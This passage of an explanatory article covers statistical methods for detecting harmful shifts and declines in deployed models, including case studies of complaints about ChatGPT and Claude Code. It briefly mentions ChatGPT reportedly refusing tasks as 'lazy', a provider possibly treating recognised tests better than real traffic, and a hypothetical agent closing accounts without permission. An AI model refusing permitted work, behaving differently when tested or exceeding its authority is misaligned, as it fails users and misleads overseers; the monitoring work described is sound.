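|---|---|---|---|
| Homes without solar panels | 5% | 80% | 50% |
| Homes with solar panels | 20% | 20% | 50% |

The overall rate of large misses was 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. It is now 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. The rate has risen by more than half, although the model's accuracy within each group has not changed.

The company removes the effect of the mix by weighting each new forecast by its group's old share divided by the group's new share, which is 1.6 for homes without panels and 0.4 for homes with them. The reweighted rate is 1.6 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.5 × 20%, or 8%, so the change in mix explains the whole increase. If large misses had also risen from 5% to 8% in homes without panels, the reweighted rate would be 10.4%. The extra 2.4 points would show that something had changed within a group.

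Analysts can also estimate the current error rate before they know the new outcomes by reweighting the old data to match the new mix, which is called importance weighting. Here the old forecasts would get weights of 0.625 and 2.5, giving an error rate of 12.5%. The estimate is correct only if the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed.

Both versions need groups that capture the differences that affect how hard homes are to predict. If the new solar homes also have batteries, which make them even harder to predict, their extra misses will look like a decline in the model.

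Reweighting also fails when the old data contain no examples of a new regime. Suppose 30% of forecasts are now for homes with heat pumps, and the old data contain none. If the company reweights the new data to the old mix, these homes get a weight of zero, so the result would be the same even if every forecast for them were wrong. If it reweights the old data to the new mix, the weight for these homes would be 30% divided by zero, which is undefined. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the statistical guarantees for importance weighting typically become meaningless when the old data do not cover the new data.

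A few old examples help only slightly. If 1% of 1,000 old forecasts were for homes with heat pumps, those ten forecasts would have to represent the 30% of current forecasts that are for such homes. A winter of record prices poses the same problem even if the mix of homes is unchanged, because no earlier day shows how the model performs at those prices.

### The running-risk test

Often the company mainly wants to know whether errors have become unacceptable, whatever the cause. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for this, and several later methods build on it. The test checks for harmful shifts, which are changes in the data that raise a model's error beyond a stated tolerance. It does not flag benign shifts, which leave the error within that tolerance.

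The analyst first chooses a loss, a score for each prediction that must lie between fixed limits. For the grid company, the loss is 1 for a large miss and 0 otherwise. The risk is the expected loss, and the running risk is the average of the expected losses since monitoring began. The test has four steps:

1. Set a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
2. Use labeled data from before release to calculate an upper confidence bound, U, on the original risk. (Labeled data are data for which the true outcome is known.)
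3. After release, update a lower confidence bound, L, on the running risk as outcomes arrive. L comes from a confidence sequence, so it remains valid however often the analyst checks it.
4. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The observations must be independent, but their distribution can keep changing.

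Suppose 8% of 1,000 pre-release forecasts were large misses. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple method for bounded losses, puts U at 12.3%. Methods that use the observed variance give tighter bounds. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the observed rate with 1,000 observations. With that margin and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the company would raise an alarm once L passed 15.5%.

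The rise from 8% to 12.5% in the solar example is within this tolerance, so the test treats it as benign. With a tolerance of 2 points, the test would treat the same rise as harmful, even though the model had not become less accurate in either group. An alarm therefore means errors are too frequent under current conditions, and the company still has to reweight or investigate to find out why.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested the method on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, looking for a 10-point rise in its error rate. Several distortions changed the images visibly, but only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful. This was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, so the size of a shift in the inputs is a poor guide to its harm.

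*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay is inversely related to the increase in risk.

### Average risk and current risk

An average over the whole record can hide a short bad regime. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current risk instead. Its null hypothesis is that the expected loss is within the limit at every step, so one step above the limit makes it false.

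The next table compares the two hypotheses for a limit of 13%, which is the original 8% plus a tolerance of 5 points.

| Rate of large misses | Is the average risk above 13%? | Is the current risk above 13%? |
|---|---|---|
| 8% for 40 weeks, 40% for 4 weeks, then 8% | Never (it peaks at 10.9%) | In weeks 41–44 |
| 40% for 4 weeks, then 8% | Until week 25 | In weeks 1–4 |
| 8% for 40 weeks, then 18% from then on | From week 81 | From week 41 |

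The average-risk test counts the same bad month as a violation just after release but as within the limit after a long good record. The test is also slow to respond to a lasting decline that follows a good record. In the last row, the average takes 40 weeks to pass the limit, and the test then needs more time to confirm the violation.

A violation of the current-risk limit can also go undetected. Timans and colleagues use an e-process with the betting formula given earlier for confidence sequences, replacing the error with the loss and the assumed bias with the limit. Suppose the company makes ten forecasts a week and always uses a stake of 1. In the first row of the table, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 31 on average over the 40 good weeks and rises by only about 7 in the four bad ones, so the test would almost certainly miss the bad month. A new e-process started in week 41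 would typically signal in the second bad week. Lowering the stake during good weeks makes the wealth fall less, but it then grows more slowly when a bad regime begins.

### Monitoring with few labels

Both tests require the true outcomes, which can be expensive to obtain. Suppose the grid company uses a model to sort customers' fault reports into urgent and routine. Each month staff check 100 reports by hand, and a second model checks another 1,500.

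The second model makes mistakes too, so the company can't simply trust its judgments. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the hand-checked cases to correct it. Their estimate of the risk in each period is

η × (judged error, unchecked cases) + (true error, checked cases) − η × (judged error, checked cases)

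where η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose the second model's judgments imply an error rate of 14% on the unchecked reports and 12% on the checked ones, where the true rate is 9%. With η at 1, the estimate is 14 + 9 − 12, or 11%. With η at 0, it is 9%, the rate from the hand-checked reports alone.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is, but a good one makes it more precise. If n cases are checked, N are unchecked and ρ is the correlation between true and judged errors, the best choice of η reduces the variance by a share of

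ρ²/(1 + n/N)

With 15 unchecked cases for each checked one, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance by 60%, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 8%. Using the second model also lets the estimate range from −η to 1 + η instead of 0 to 1, which widens the confidence bound. Zhang and colleagues show that alarms come sooner only if the lower variance narrows the bound by more than the larger range widens it.

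The alarm rule is the same as in the running-risk test. Its false-alarm guarantee requires bounded losses, independent cases, some checked cases in every period and an η chosen only from earlier data. The checked and unchecked cases must also come from the same distribution. If staff check only the reports that customers complain about, the correction will be biased.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one checked and 15 unchecked cases at each step. They allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, much more than the usual 5%. In an image-recognition experiment with gradually increasing noise, the true running risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the checked cases raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels after release raised no alarm during the experiment.

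In another experiment, a monitored small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200 on. The running risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm about 220 steps later, at about step 500, and the labels-only test about 250 steps later, at about step 530. A better second model shortened the delay further. With η adjusted to recent data, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five judges and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. In a separate image test with an inaccurate second model, the adjusted version did about as well as the labels-only test, while a version with a fixed η could do worse.

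In this experiment, the language model's risk rose because the researchers added questions that another model had answered incorrectly. The model did not change, so the alarm correctly detected harm that came entirely from harder inputs. Zhang and colleagues say their test targets persistent degradation, whereas other tests target current risk. But their test averages over time without comparing regimes, so a severe temporary problem soon after release could also set it off.

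### Disagreement among models

Sometimes the company has to decide before any outcomes are available. A hospital that predicts whether patients will die within two weeks has to wait two weeks to learn whether it was right. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called D3M for such cases. It relies on the idea that models that fit the original data equally well should mostly agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

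The researchers train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over scores for each possible answer. They sample from this distribution to get many alternative sets of predictions without training many separate models, and average over it to get the main prediction.

To calibrate the test before release, the researchers take a random sample of inputs from original data that the network did not train on. They draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for the sample and record the largest share of inputs on which any one set disagrees with the main predictions. They repeat this with 1,000 random samples to learn how much disagreement is normal.

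During deployment, the method calculates the same maximum for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it is unusually high. For example, if 95% of the calibration values are below 22% and the new batch's maximum is 27%, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues applied D3M to a model that predicts death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model was trained on data from before 2018 and lost little or no accuracy through 2021. D3M gave few false alarms over that time, even though the death rate rose from 3.5% in the second half of 2019 to 4.5% in the first half of 2020.

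They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients aged 85 and over. Accuracy fell clearly as the share of older patients rose, and D3M detected the decline about as well as the best competing methods. As in the solar example, the model had not changed, but more of the patients were of a kind it predicted poorly.

D3M needs fairly large batches to be reliable. The next table gives its average detection rate on two public datasets in which a model loses accuracy on data from new hospitals.

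| Inputs per batch | Heart disease | Cancer in tissue images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 100% |

These averages include only training runs in which D3M gave false alarms on less than 10% of batches of original data. A hospital can make the same check before release, but it may need several attempts because the method is sensitive to its settings and can flag every batch if they are unsuitable.

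Even with more data, D3M can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs stay the same. If a new treatment halved the death rate among otherwise similar patients, the model would overpredict deaths, but the disagreement D3M measures would not change. The theory behind D3M assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

The method can also fail if the alternative models already disagree strongly on the original data. The new inputs may then cause no more disagreement than the old ones, even though the model has become less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case the detection rate is barely higher than the false-alarm rate, however large the batch. They recommend starting with a more accurate model to make this problem less likely.

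### Predicting errors without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. The analyst uses labeled data to find a cutoff such that most cases with a predicted error above it have large actual errors. After release, the analyst tracks the share of cases above the cutoff, subtracts the share wrongly flagged in the original data, and raises an alarm if the result is too far above the original share of large errors.

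The second model only has to rank cases roughly. Across four datasets, the second models explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still found 40% to 90% of the large errors. Usually, less than a quarter of the cases they flagged were false alarms.

Unlike D3M, this method limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. D3M tests one batch at a time, so a hospital that used it weekly at the 5% level would accumulate false alarms. But Amoukou and colleagues' guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common after release, and this assumption can fail when a difficult group grows. Suppose every wrong flag is in a solar home and wrong flags make up 2% of forecasts. If solar homes grow from 20% to 50% of forecasts, wrong flags will rise to 5%, and the test will overstate the increase in large errors by 3 percentage points. Like D3M, the method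 misses a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs stay the same.

### Changed users or broken data?

A model's recorded inputs can change even when the behaviour they describe has not. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, consider a music-streaming service that predicts which users will cancel. Suppose the recorded listening activity suddenly falls. Users may be listening less, and more of them will then probably cancel. Or the software may have failed to match some users with their listening records and entered zeros, which leaves their actual risk of cancelling unchanged. Both causes can produce the same shift in the recorded activity.

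Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, without using the new outcomes. They compared importance weighting with a method based on optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones and assumes the outcomes have stayed the same. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| Cause of the drop in recorded activity | Assume no change in accuracy | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
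|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records fail to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well only for the cause it assumes. Importance weighting is nearly exact when users really do listen less. When records fail to match, it treats active users with false zeros as likely to cancel, and does worse than assuming that nothing changed. When both causes are present, both methods do worse than assuming no change.

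Analysts therefore need information from outside the inputs, such as a log of which records failed to match. Leest and colleagues use this information to recreate the fault in old data with known outcomes. They then reweight those data using variables the fault did not affect, and run the model on the result. For missing data in the streaming example, the estimated F1 score had an average error of 0.07 with this method, compared with 0.10 for importance weighting and 0.11 for assuming no change.

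The same approach can estimate how much accuracy a repair would restore. In a twelve-week simulation with five faults, failures in matching affected many records in week 6, but fixing them would have improved accuracy only a little. Correcting an error in monetary units in week 9 would have helped far more.

Leest and colleagues simulated the faults in these experiments, and in most of the experiments they assumed that engineers had identified every fault correctly. The reweighting step also needs old data that cover the current users, and a stable relation between the variables it uses and everything else. In week 8 of the simulation, accuracy fell sharply as the cancellation rate nearly doubled, and the method did not detect the drop. The simulated faults did not cause the drop, and the researchers did not establish what did.

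### Present harm and persistence

None of these methods tests whether a problem will continue in another regime. Their results still include the regime effect, r, so a bad winter can cause a correct alarm even if the model has no persistent bias.

| Method | What it reveals about present harm | What it reveals about persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Whether errors changed within known groups | Nothing from one regime, but analysts can compare the results across several |
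| Average-risk test, with full or few labels | Whether average error since release has exceeded the limit | Little, since a bad first month can cause an alarm |
| Current-risk test | Whether error has exceeded the limit at least once | Nothing about how long the excess lasts |
| Disagreement or predicted errors | Whether the inputs suggest that the model is less reliable | Only whether such inputs keep arriving |
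| Counterfactual model testing | How much accuracy a known fault costs | Indirect evidence, since a data fault usually lasts until someone repairs it |

To see whether the model's errors persist, the grid company can compare the reweighted error rates of several seasons. Suppose the reweighted rate of large misses is 2.4 points above the original rate in one winter, then 0.2 points above it and 0.4 points below it in the next two winters. The company would have been right to respond to the first winter's errors, but the later winters give it little reason to think the model has a lasting flaw.

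## When users say a language model has got worse, how can it be checked?

People who use a large language model over the internet usually can't inspect its inputs and errors the way a grid company can. They see their own conversations and other people's complaints. The provider can change the model, the servers that run it, or the software and standing instructions around it. Any of these changes can make the answers worse, but complaints can also increase without any of them.

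### What complaints measure

The number of complaints in a week is roughly the number of users, times the bad experiences per user, times the share of those experiences that people report. If the number of users doubles and news coverage doubles the share reported, complaints quadruple even though the service is the same. Spontaneous reports about vaccines have the same weakness.

Users may also complain sincerely because of chance alone. Suppose each user makes 100 requests a week and 2% of the answers are badly wrong. A typical user gets two bad answers, but about 1.5% of users get six or more. Among 100,000 users, about 1,500 people a week would see at least three times the average failure rate, and they are the most likely to post about it.

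Users' tasks and expectations change too. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, a developer of another product built on language models wrote that heavy users always report a decline, even when the product's statistics show none. They may repeat the "same task" on a program that has become larger and more complex over a month. The developer had also announced several improvements before releasing them, and users immediately praised the better performance. This is one person's anecdote, but it shows how an announcement alone can change what users report.

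Users can draw the wrong conclusion even from their own logs. In 2026 bcherny, a member of the team behind Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, responded to a user's detailed analysis of its logs, explaining that one update had hidden the model's reasoning from the display without reducing the reasoning itself. Anyone who measured the visible reasoning would have found a sharp drop.

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints about declining Claude Code* mentions earlier waves of complaints about OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and Anthropic's Claude in 2024. OpenAI denied making major changes, and many people blamed rising expectations for the complaints. In the 2024 case, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison that it had not changed the model or the system that runs it.

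An investigation can also find a mixture of causes. In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team looked into complaints about Codex, the company's programming agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but did find several smaller faults, along with gradual shifts in behavior that new features had partly encouraged.

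### Rerunning fixed tasks

A user or outside group can check for a decline by choosing tasks that a program can grade and sending them to the live service at regular intervals. Because the tasks and grading stay the same, publicity, expectations and changes in users' work can't affect the score, and the inputs don't need reweighting. If the score falls by more than chance would explain, something in the service or the testing setup has changed.

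Such a test covers only the conditions it recreates. Short tasks would miss a fault that appears when someone returns to a long session after a break. Tasks sent directly to the model would miss a fault in the app that most people use. A provider could also recognize the test and treat it better than ordinary traffic, a risk several people raised in the Hacker News discussion.

Faults that affect few requests are hard to detect. Suppose the normal success rate is 58%, and a fault lowers it by 20 percentage points on the requests it reaches. If the fault reaches 16% of requests, the overall rate falls by 3.2 points. Detecting that with 80% power takes about 1,900 runs, even if the tester knows the normal rate exactly. If the fault reaches 0.8% of requests, the overall rate falls by 0.16 points, and detecting that takes about 750,000 runs.

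Researchers can check more cheaply whether a model has changed at all. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does this using the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent single-token requests to 189 services run by 10 providers, collecting more than 1.7 million responses. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details, though one of the two said it made changes regularly.

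Many services don't reveal these probabilities, but the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output. It searches for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, since even a small change to the model can then alter which answer it gives. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that relies on output alone. Neither method shows whether a change made the model better or worse, so a tester still needs tasks with known answers.

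### The winter-break test

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become "lazy" and was refusing tasks. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the behavior was unintentional. Some users suggested that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December.

The developer Rob Lynch tested this idea on GPT-4 Turbo in an experiment that Willison quotes. Lynch repeatedly asked the model to write the same machine-learning program. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, gave the date as either May or December. The 477 answers for May averaged 4,298 characters, and the 477 for December averaged 4,086, about 5% shorter. A t test gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

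At least one attempt to reproduce the difference failed, but this counts against the result only if the attempt was large enough to detect it. Judging by Lynch's figures, the lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. With 80 answers per date, a test would miss a true difference of 212 characters about 43% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 140 answers per date.

It matters little to the t test if answer lengths don't follow a bell curve, because averages of 477 answers per date nearly will, unless a few answers are extremely long. A more serious problem is that all 954 answers came from one request, so they can't show how December affects answers to other requests.

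Changing a word in a prompt can alter the length of an answer for reasons unrelated to the seasons. Suppose that changing May to December has no effect on average, but its effect varies between requests with a standard deviation of 200 characters. The standard error for one request with 477 answers per date is then

√(200² + 2 × 630²/477) = 204 characters

The observed difference of 212 characters is about one standard error from zero. If Lynch had spread the answers over 40 different requests, with 12 answers to each request on each date, the standard error would have been about 52 characters, and the same difference would have been about four standard errors from zero.

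Even that result would show only that answers differed between May and December. Testing all twelve months would show whether December was unusual or any two months could differ by as much. Shorter answers are not necessarily worse, so someone would also have to check whether the programs worked.

### MarginLab's tracker

In January 2026, a group called MarginLab began publishing the results of a daily test of Claude Code. The test ran Claude Code on 50 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark and recorded the share it solved. By the end of the month, that share was 54% over 655 runs, down from a baseline of 58%, and MarginLab labeled the drop statistically significant.

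MarginLab treated each run as an independent trial that either passes or fails. On that assumption, one day's score has a margin of error of about 14 points, so daily changes reveal very little. Over 655 runs the standard error is

√(0.58 × 0.42/655) = 1.9 points

The 4-point fall is 2.1 standard errors, just enough to be significant at the 5% level. But this calculation treats the earlier success rate of 58% as exact, when it was also estimated from a limited number of runs. The next table shows the result without that assumption, using a hypothetical number of baseline runs.

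| Calculation | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline known to be exactly 58% | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| Baseline estimated from 655 runs | 2.7 | 0.14 |
| Baseline estimated from 50 runs | 7.2 | 0.58 |
| 655 baseline runs, each task compared with itself | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| The same, but drawing a conclusion about other tasks | 3.4 | 0.24 |

The last two rows apply if the tracker repeated the same 50 tasks. Some tasks are almost always solved and others almost never. Repeating the same tasks can make the test more precise because these differences cancel when the tester compares each task's later results with its earlier ones. The fourth row applies if the differences between tasks account for half the variance of a single run.

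Repeated tasks are less useful for judging whether Claude Code got worse at programming in general, because an update might help with some tasks and hurt with others. The last row assumes that changes in the success rate vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. More runs of the same 50 tasks would not reduce the uncertainty from this variation, just as more forecasts from one season do not show how seasons differ. Runs on the same day can also share a server problem or software version, which would add to the uncertainty.

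The tracker tested daily, weekly and monthly results for significance, and repeated tests raise the chance of a false alarm. One commenter asked whether January 8, when the record began, was an unusually good day. If the baseline was high by chance, later scores would tend to be lower even if the model had not got worse.

The fall may also have had a real but temporary cause. A member of the Claude Code team said that the company introduced a fault on January 26 and removed it on January 28. At 50 runs a day, the fault could have affected about 150 of the 655 runs. To explain the whole 4-point fall, it would have had to lower the success rate by about 17 points on those days. Comparing the daily scores could test this explanation, though three days of runs would still have a margin of error of about 8 points.

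Ofir Press, a co-creator of the original SWE-bench benchmark, suggested using 300 tasks and running them five to ten times a day. Five runs a day would reduce the daily margin of error to about 2.5 points, if the runs were independent. MarginLab's developer said 50 tasks cost roughly $100 to $150, so five runs of 300 tasks would cost roughly $3,000 to $4,500 a day.

### Error bars for model evaluations

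Researchers who evaluate language models face the same problems. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies experimental design theory to these evaluations and recommends ways to reduce noise and report precision. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* identifies gaps in the statistical analysis of a published comparison of 25 models on school mathematics problems and offers a more rigorous analysis.

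The usual formula for a margin of error is especially inaccurate when a test is small and the scores are near 0 or 100%. If a model solves 49 of 50 tasks, the formula gives a 95% interval of 94% to 102%, even though no score can exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, gives 89.5% to 99.6%. If the model solves all 50, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval extends down to 93%. A tracker that used the usual formula could then report one later failure as a significant decline.

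For a score near 58%, the two intervals are almost the same, so this problem does not explain MarginLab's result. The main weakness of that result was the baseline. With equal numbers of runs before and after a suspected change, detecting a 4-point fall with 80% power takes about 2,400 independent runs in each period. At 50 runs a day, each period would last 48 days, and a short-lived fault could start and end in less time.

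### September 2025: three faults in the servers

In August and early September 2025, many users complained, correctly, that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4, with more requests affected from August 29 | Worse answers for some conversations |
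| Faulty server settings | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English text, and errors in code |
| Fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | Haiku 3.5, from August 26 to early September; Opus 3, until September 12; possibly Sonnet 4 | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out |

The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic between servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server during the incident.

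These faults looked like ordinary variation because users' experiences differed so much. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. If 16% of requests had been misrouted independently, 83% of ten-message conversations would have contained at least one. If routing instead stayed the same throughout each conversation, 16% of conversations would be affected in every message and the rest in none, so two users could honestly give opposite accounts of the same model on the same day.

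Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. In the passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company adds that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Engineers also had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. Negative reports rose sharply on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but the team did not immediately connect the two.

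Amazon also offers Claude, so it might have helped to send the same tasks to its service and Anthropic's during the same hours. If the tasks were too hard, both scores should have been low, so a lower score on Anthropic's service alone would have pointed to a fault there. At the peak, only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's service were misrouted, about a ninetieth of the highest rate on Anthropic's own. The compiler fault and the faulty settings did not affect outside services.

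To isolate the faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguished working systems from broken ones more reliably. It traced the compiler fault to an operation that selected likely next tokens approximately, and replaced it with an exact one. Anthropic confirmed this fault on Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, so the evidence for Sonnet 4 is weaker. Engineers still reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution.

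On September 9, Anthropic said in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had fixed two faults and was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the affected models. A user who took the first notice as a full explanation would have dismissed some complaints too early.

### April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

Another wave of complaints followed in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had canceled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three product changes. The company's API, which gives developers direct access, was unaffected.

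On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much faster answers on most tasks. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company made high effort the default again on April 7 after complaints.

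On March 26, a change meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume introduced a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it kept doing so on every turn. The model lost the reasons for its earlier decisions and became repetitive and forgetful. The bug affected the same two models until Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

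On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The instruction applied to Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7. The company had tested it for several weeks without finding a decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

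A drop on one of several evaluations could be partly due to chance. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely, but the figure may not apply to other tasks. Anthropic still had good reason to withdraw the instruction, because it was easy to remove and its only clear benefit was shorter output.

The idle-session bug was harder to find. It passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments initially kept engineers from reproducing it. One of these, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. It took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later planned to have more of its staff use the exact version released to the public.

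### Separating several short faults from one decline

The 2026 faults started and ended on different dates, and they covered most of a seven-week period.

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Idle-session bug | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Yes | No | No |
| March 26 to April 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 8–10 | No | Yes | No |
| April 11–15 | No | No | No |
| April 16–20 | No | No | Yes |

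Suppose the first two changes each lowered the average success rate by 2 points, the third lowered it by 3, and the effects added up. The average loss would be 2.2 points in March and 2.5 points in the first 20 days of April. The monthly averages would look like one persistent decline, although none of the changes lasted the whole period and performance was normal from April 11 to 15.

A tester can avoid this mistake by recording the software version, model, settings and time of every run, then grouping the scores by version instead of by month. The tester can also infer from the log who should have been affected. If the lower default effort caused the decline, users who had chosen high effort should not have noticed it before March 26. If the idle-session bug caused it, sessions without long breaks should have gone normally. Someone who used the API directly should have seen no decline from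 any of the three changes.

Matching dates are only a clue, because several changes can happen on the same day. Engineers can test a suspected cause by running the same tasks on two versions that differ only in that change. Alternating between the versions lets server conditions affect both equally. Detecting a drop from 58% to 55% with 80% power takes about 4,300 independent runs of each version. Comparing the two versions' results task by task would halve that number, under the assumption used for MarginLab.

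Changes can also interact. Anthropic found that the length limits hurt programming quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. If two instructions are harmful only together, removing either one restores performance, though neither is the sole cause. If either instruction alone causes all the harm, removing just one has no effect. Engineers can detect both patterns by adding each change separately to the old version, as well as removing each from the new one. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions.

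The change that triggers a fault is sometimes not its cause. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped the most likely token. On August 26, 2025, it removed the workaround because engineers believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault in the compiler. With a version log, engineers would have identified the August change as the trigger. Reversing it would have protected users but left the compiler fault in place. The fault's behavior also changed with unrelated operations and with whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. One successful run therefore did not show that the fault was gone, and engineers had to repeat each comparison many times under live-service conditions.

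## What changes when the misbehavior is rare?

Engineers can measure a fall in a programming agent's success rate because every run either passes or fails. But serious misbehavior, such as an AI agent breaking into a real company's computers, may occur only a few times a year or never appear in testing. An analyst then has only a count of incidents, which a single unusual regime or a more thorough search can multiply.

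### A record with no incidents

Suppose the grid company tries out an AI agent that handles customers' requests and can change their accounts. The company worries that the agent might close an account without permission, but in 3,000 trial requests it never does. If each request independently has a probability p of causing such an incident, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small p the expression is close to e^(−3000p), so the bound is −ln(0.05)/3,000 ≈ 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 100,000 requests a month, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 wrongly closed accounts, so the trial doesn't rule out a serious problem.

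The bound applies only to the mix of requests in the trial. If 30 of the 3,000 requests came from customers disputing a bill, the bound for that group alone is 9.5%. If none did, the trial gives no bound for disputes, even though customers could send thousands of them in a winter when prices are high.

The bound also fails if the requests are correlated. If the trial consisted of 30 different requests repeated 100 times each, and the agent always handled a given request the same way, the effective sample size would be 30 and the bound would again be 9.5%.

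### Five incidents when one was expected

Now suppose the company releases the agent and expects one incident per quarter, the rate under its previous system. The first quarter brings five. If incidents are independent and their underlying rate is fixed, the count follows a Poisson distribution. With a mean of one, the chance of exactly k incidents is e⁻¹/k!, so the chance of four or fewer is

e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) = 0.996

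That leaves about 0.4% for five or more.

The rate may instead differ between quarters, because some bring more disputes or stranger requests. Let λ be the expected number of incidents in a particular quarter, and suppose it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one. Low values of λ are then the most common, and high values are increasingly rare. The density is e^(−λ), and averaging the Poisson probability over it gives

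P(k) = ∫ (e^(−λ) λᵏ/k!) e^(−λ) dλ = 1/2ᵏ⁺¹

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The chance of no incidents is 1/2, the chance of one is 1/4, and so on. The chance of at least five is 1/32, or 3.1%, more than eight times the Poisson figure.

| Incidents in a quarter | Fixed rate | Rate varies between quarters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 50% |
| At least 3 | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 4 | 1.9% | 6.3% |
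| At least 5 | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| At least 7 | 0.008% | 0.8% |

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, which is one here. A varying rate adds its own variance, also one here, for a total of two. Counts with this extra variance are called overdispersed. The extra variance corresponds to σ₀² in the earlier formulas, and the company can't estimate it from a single quarter.

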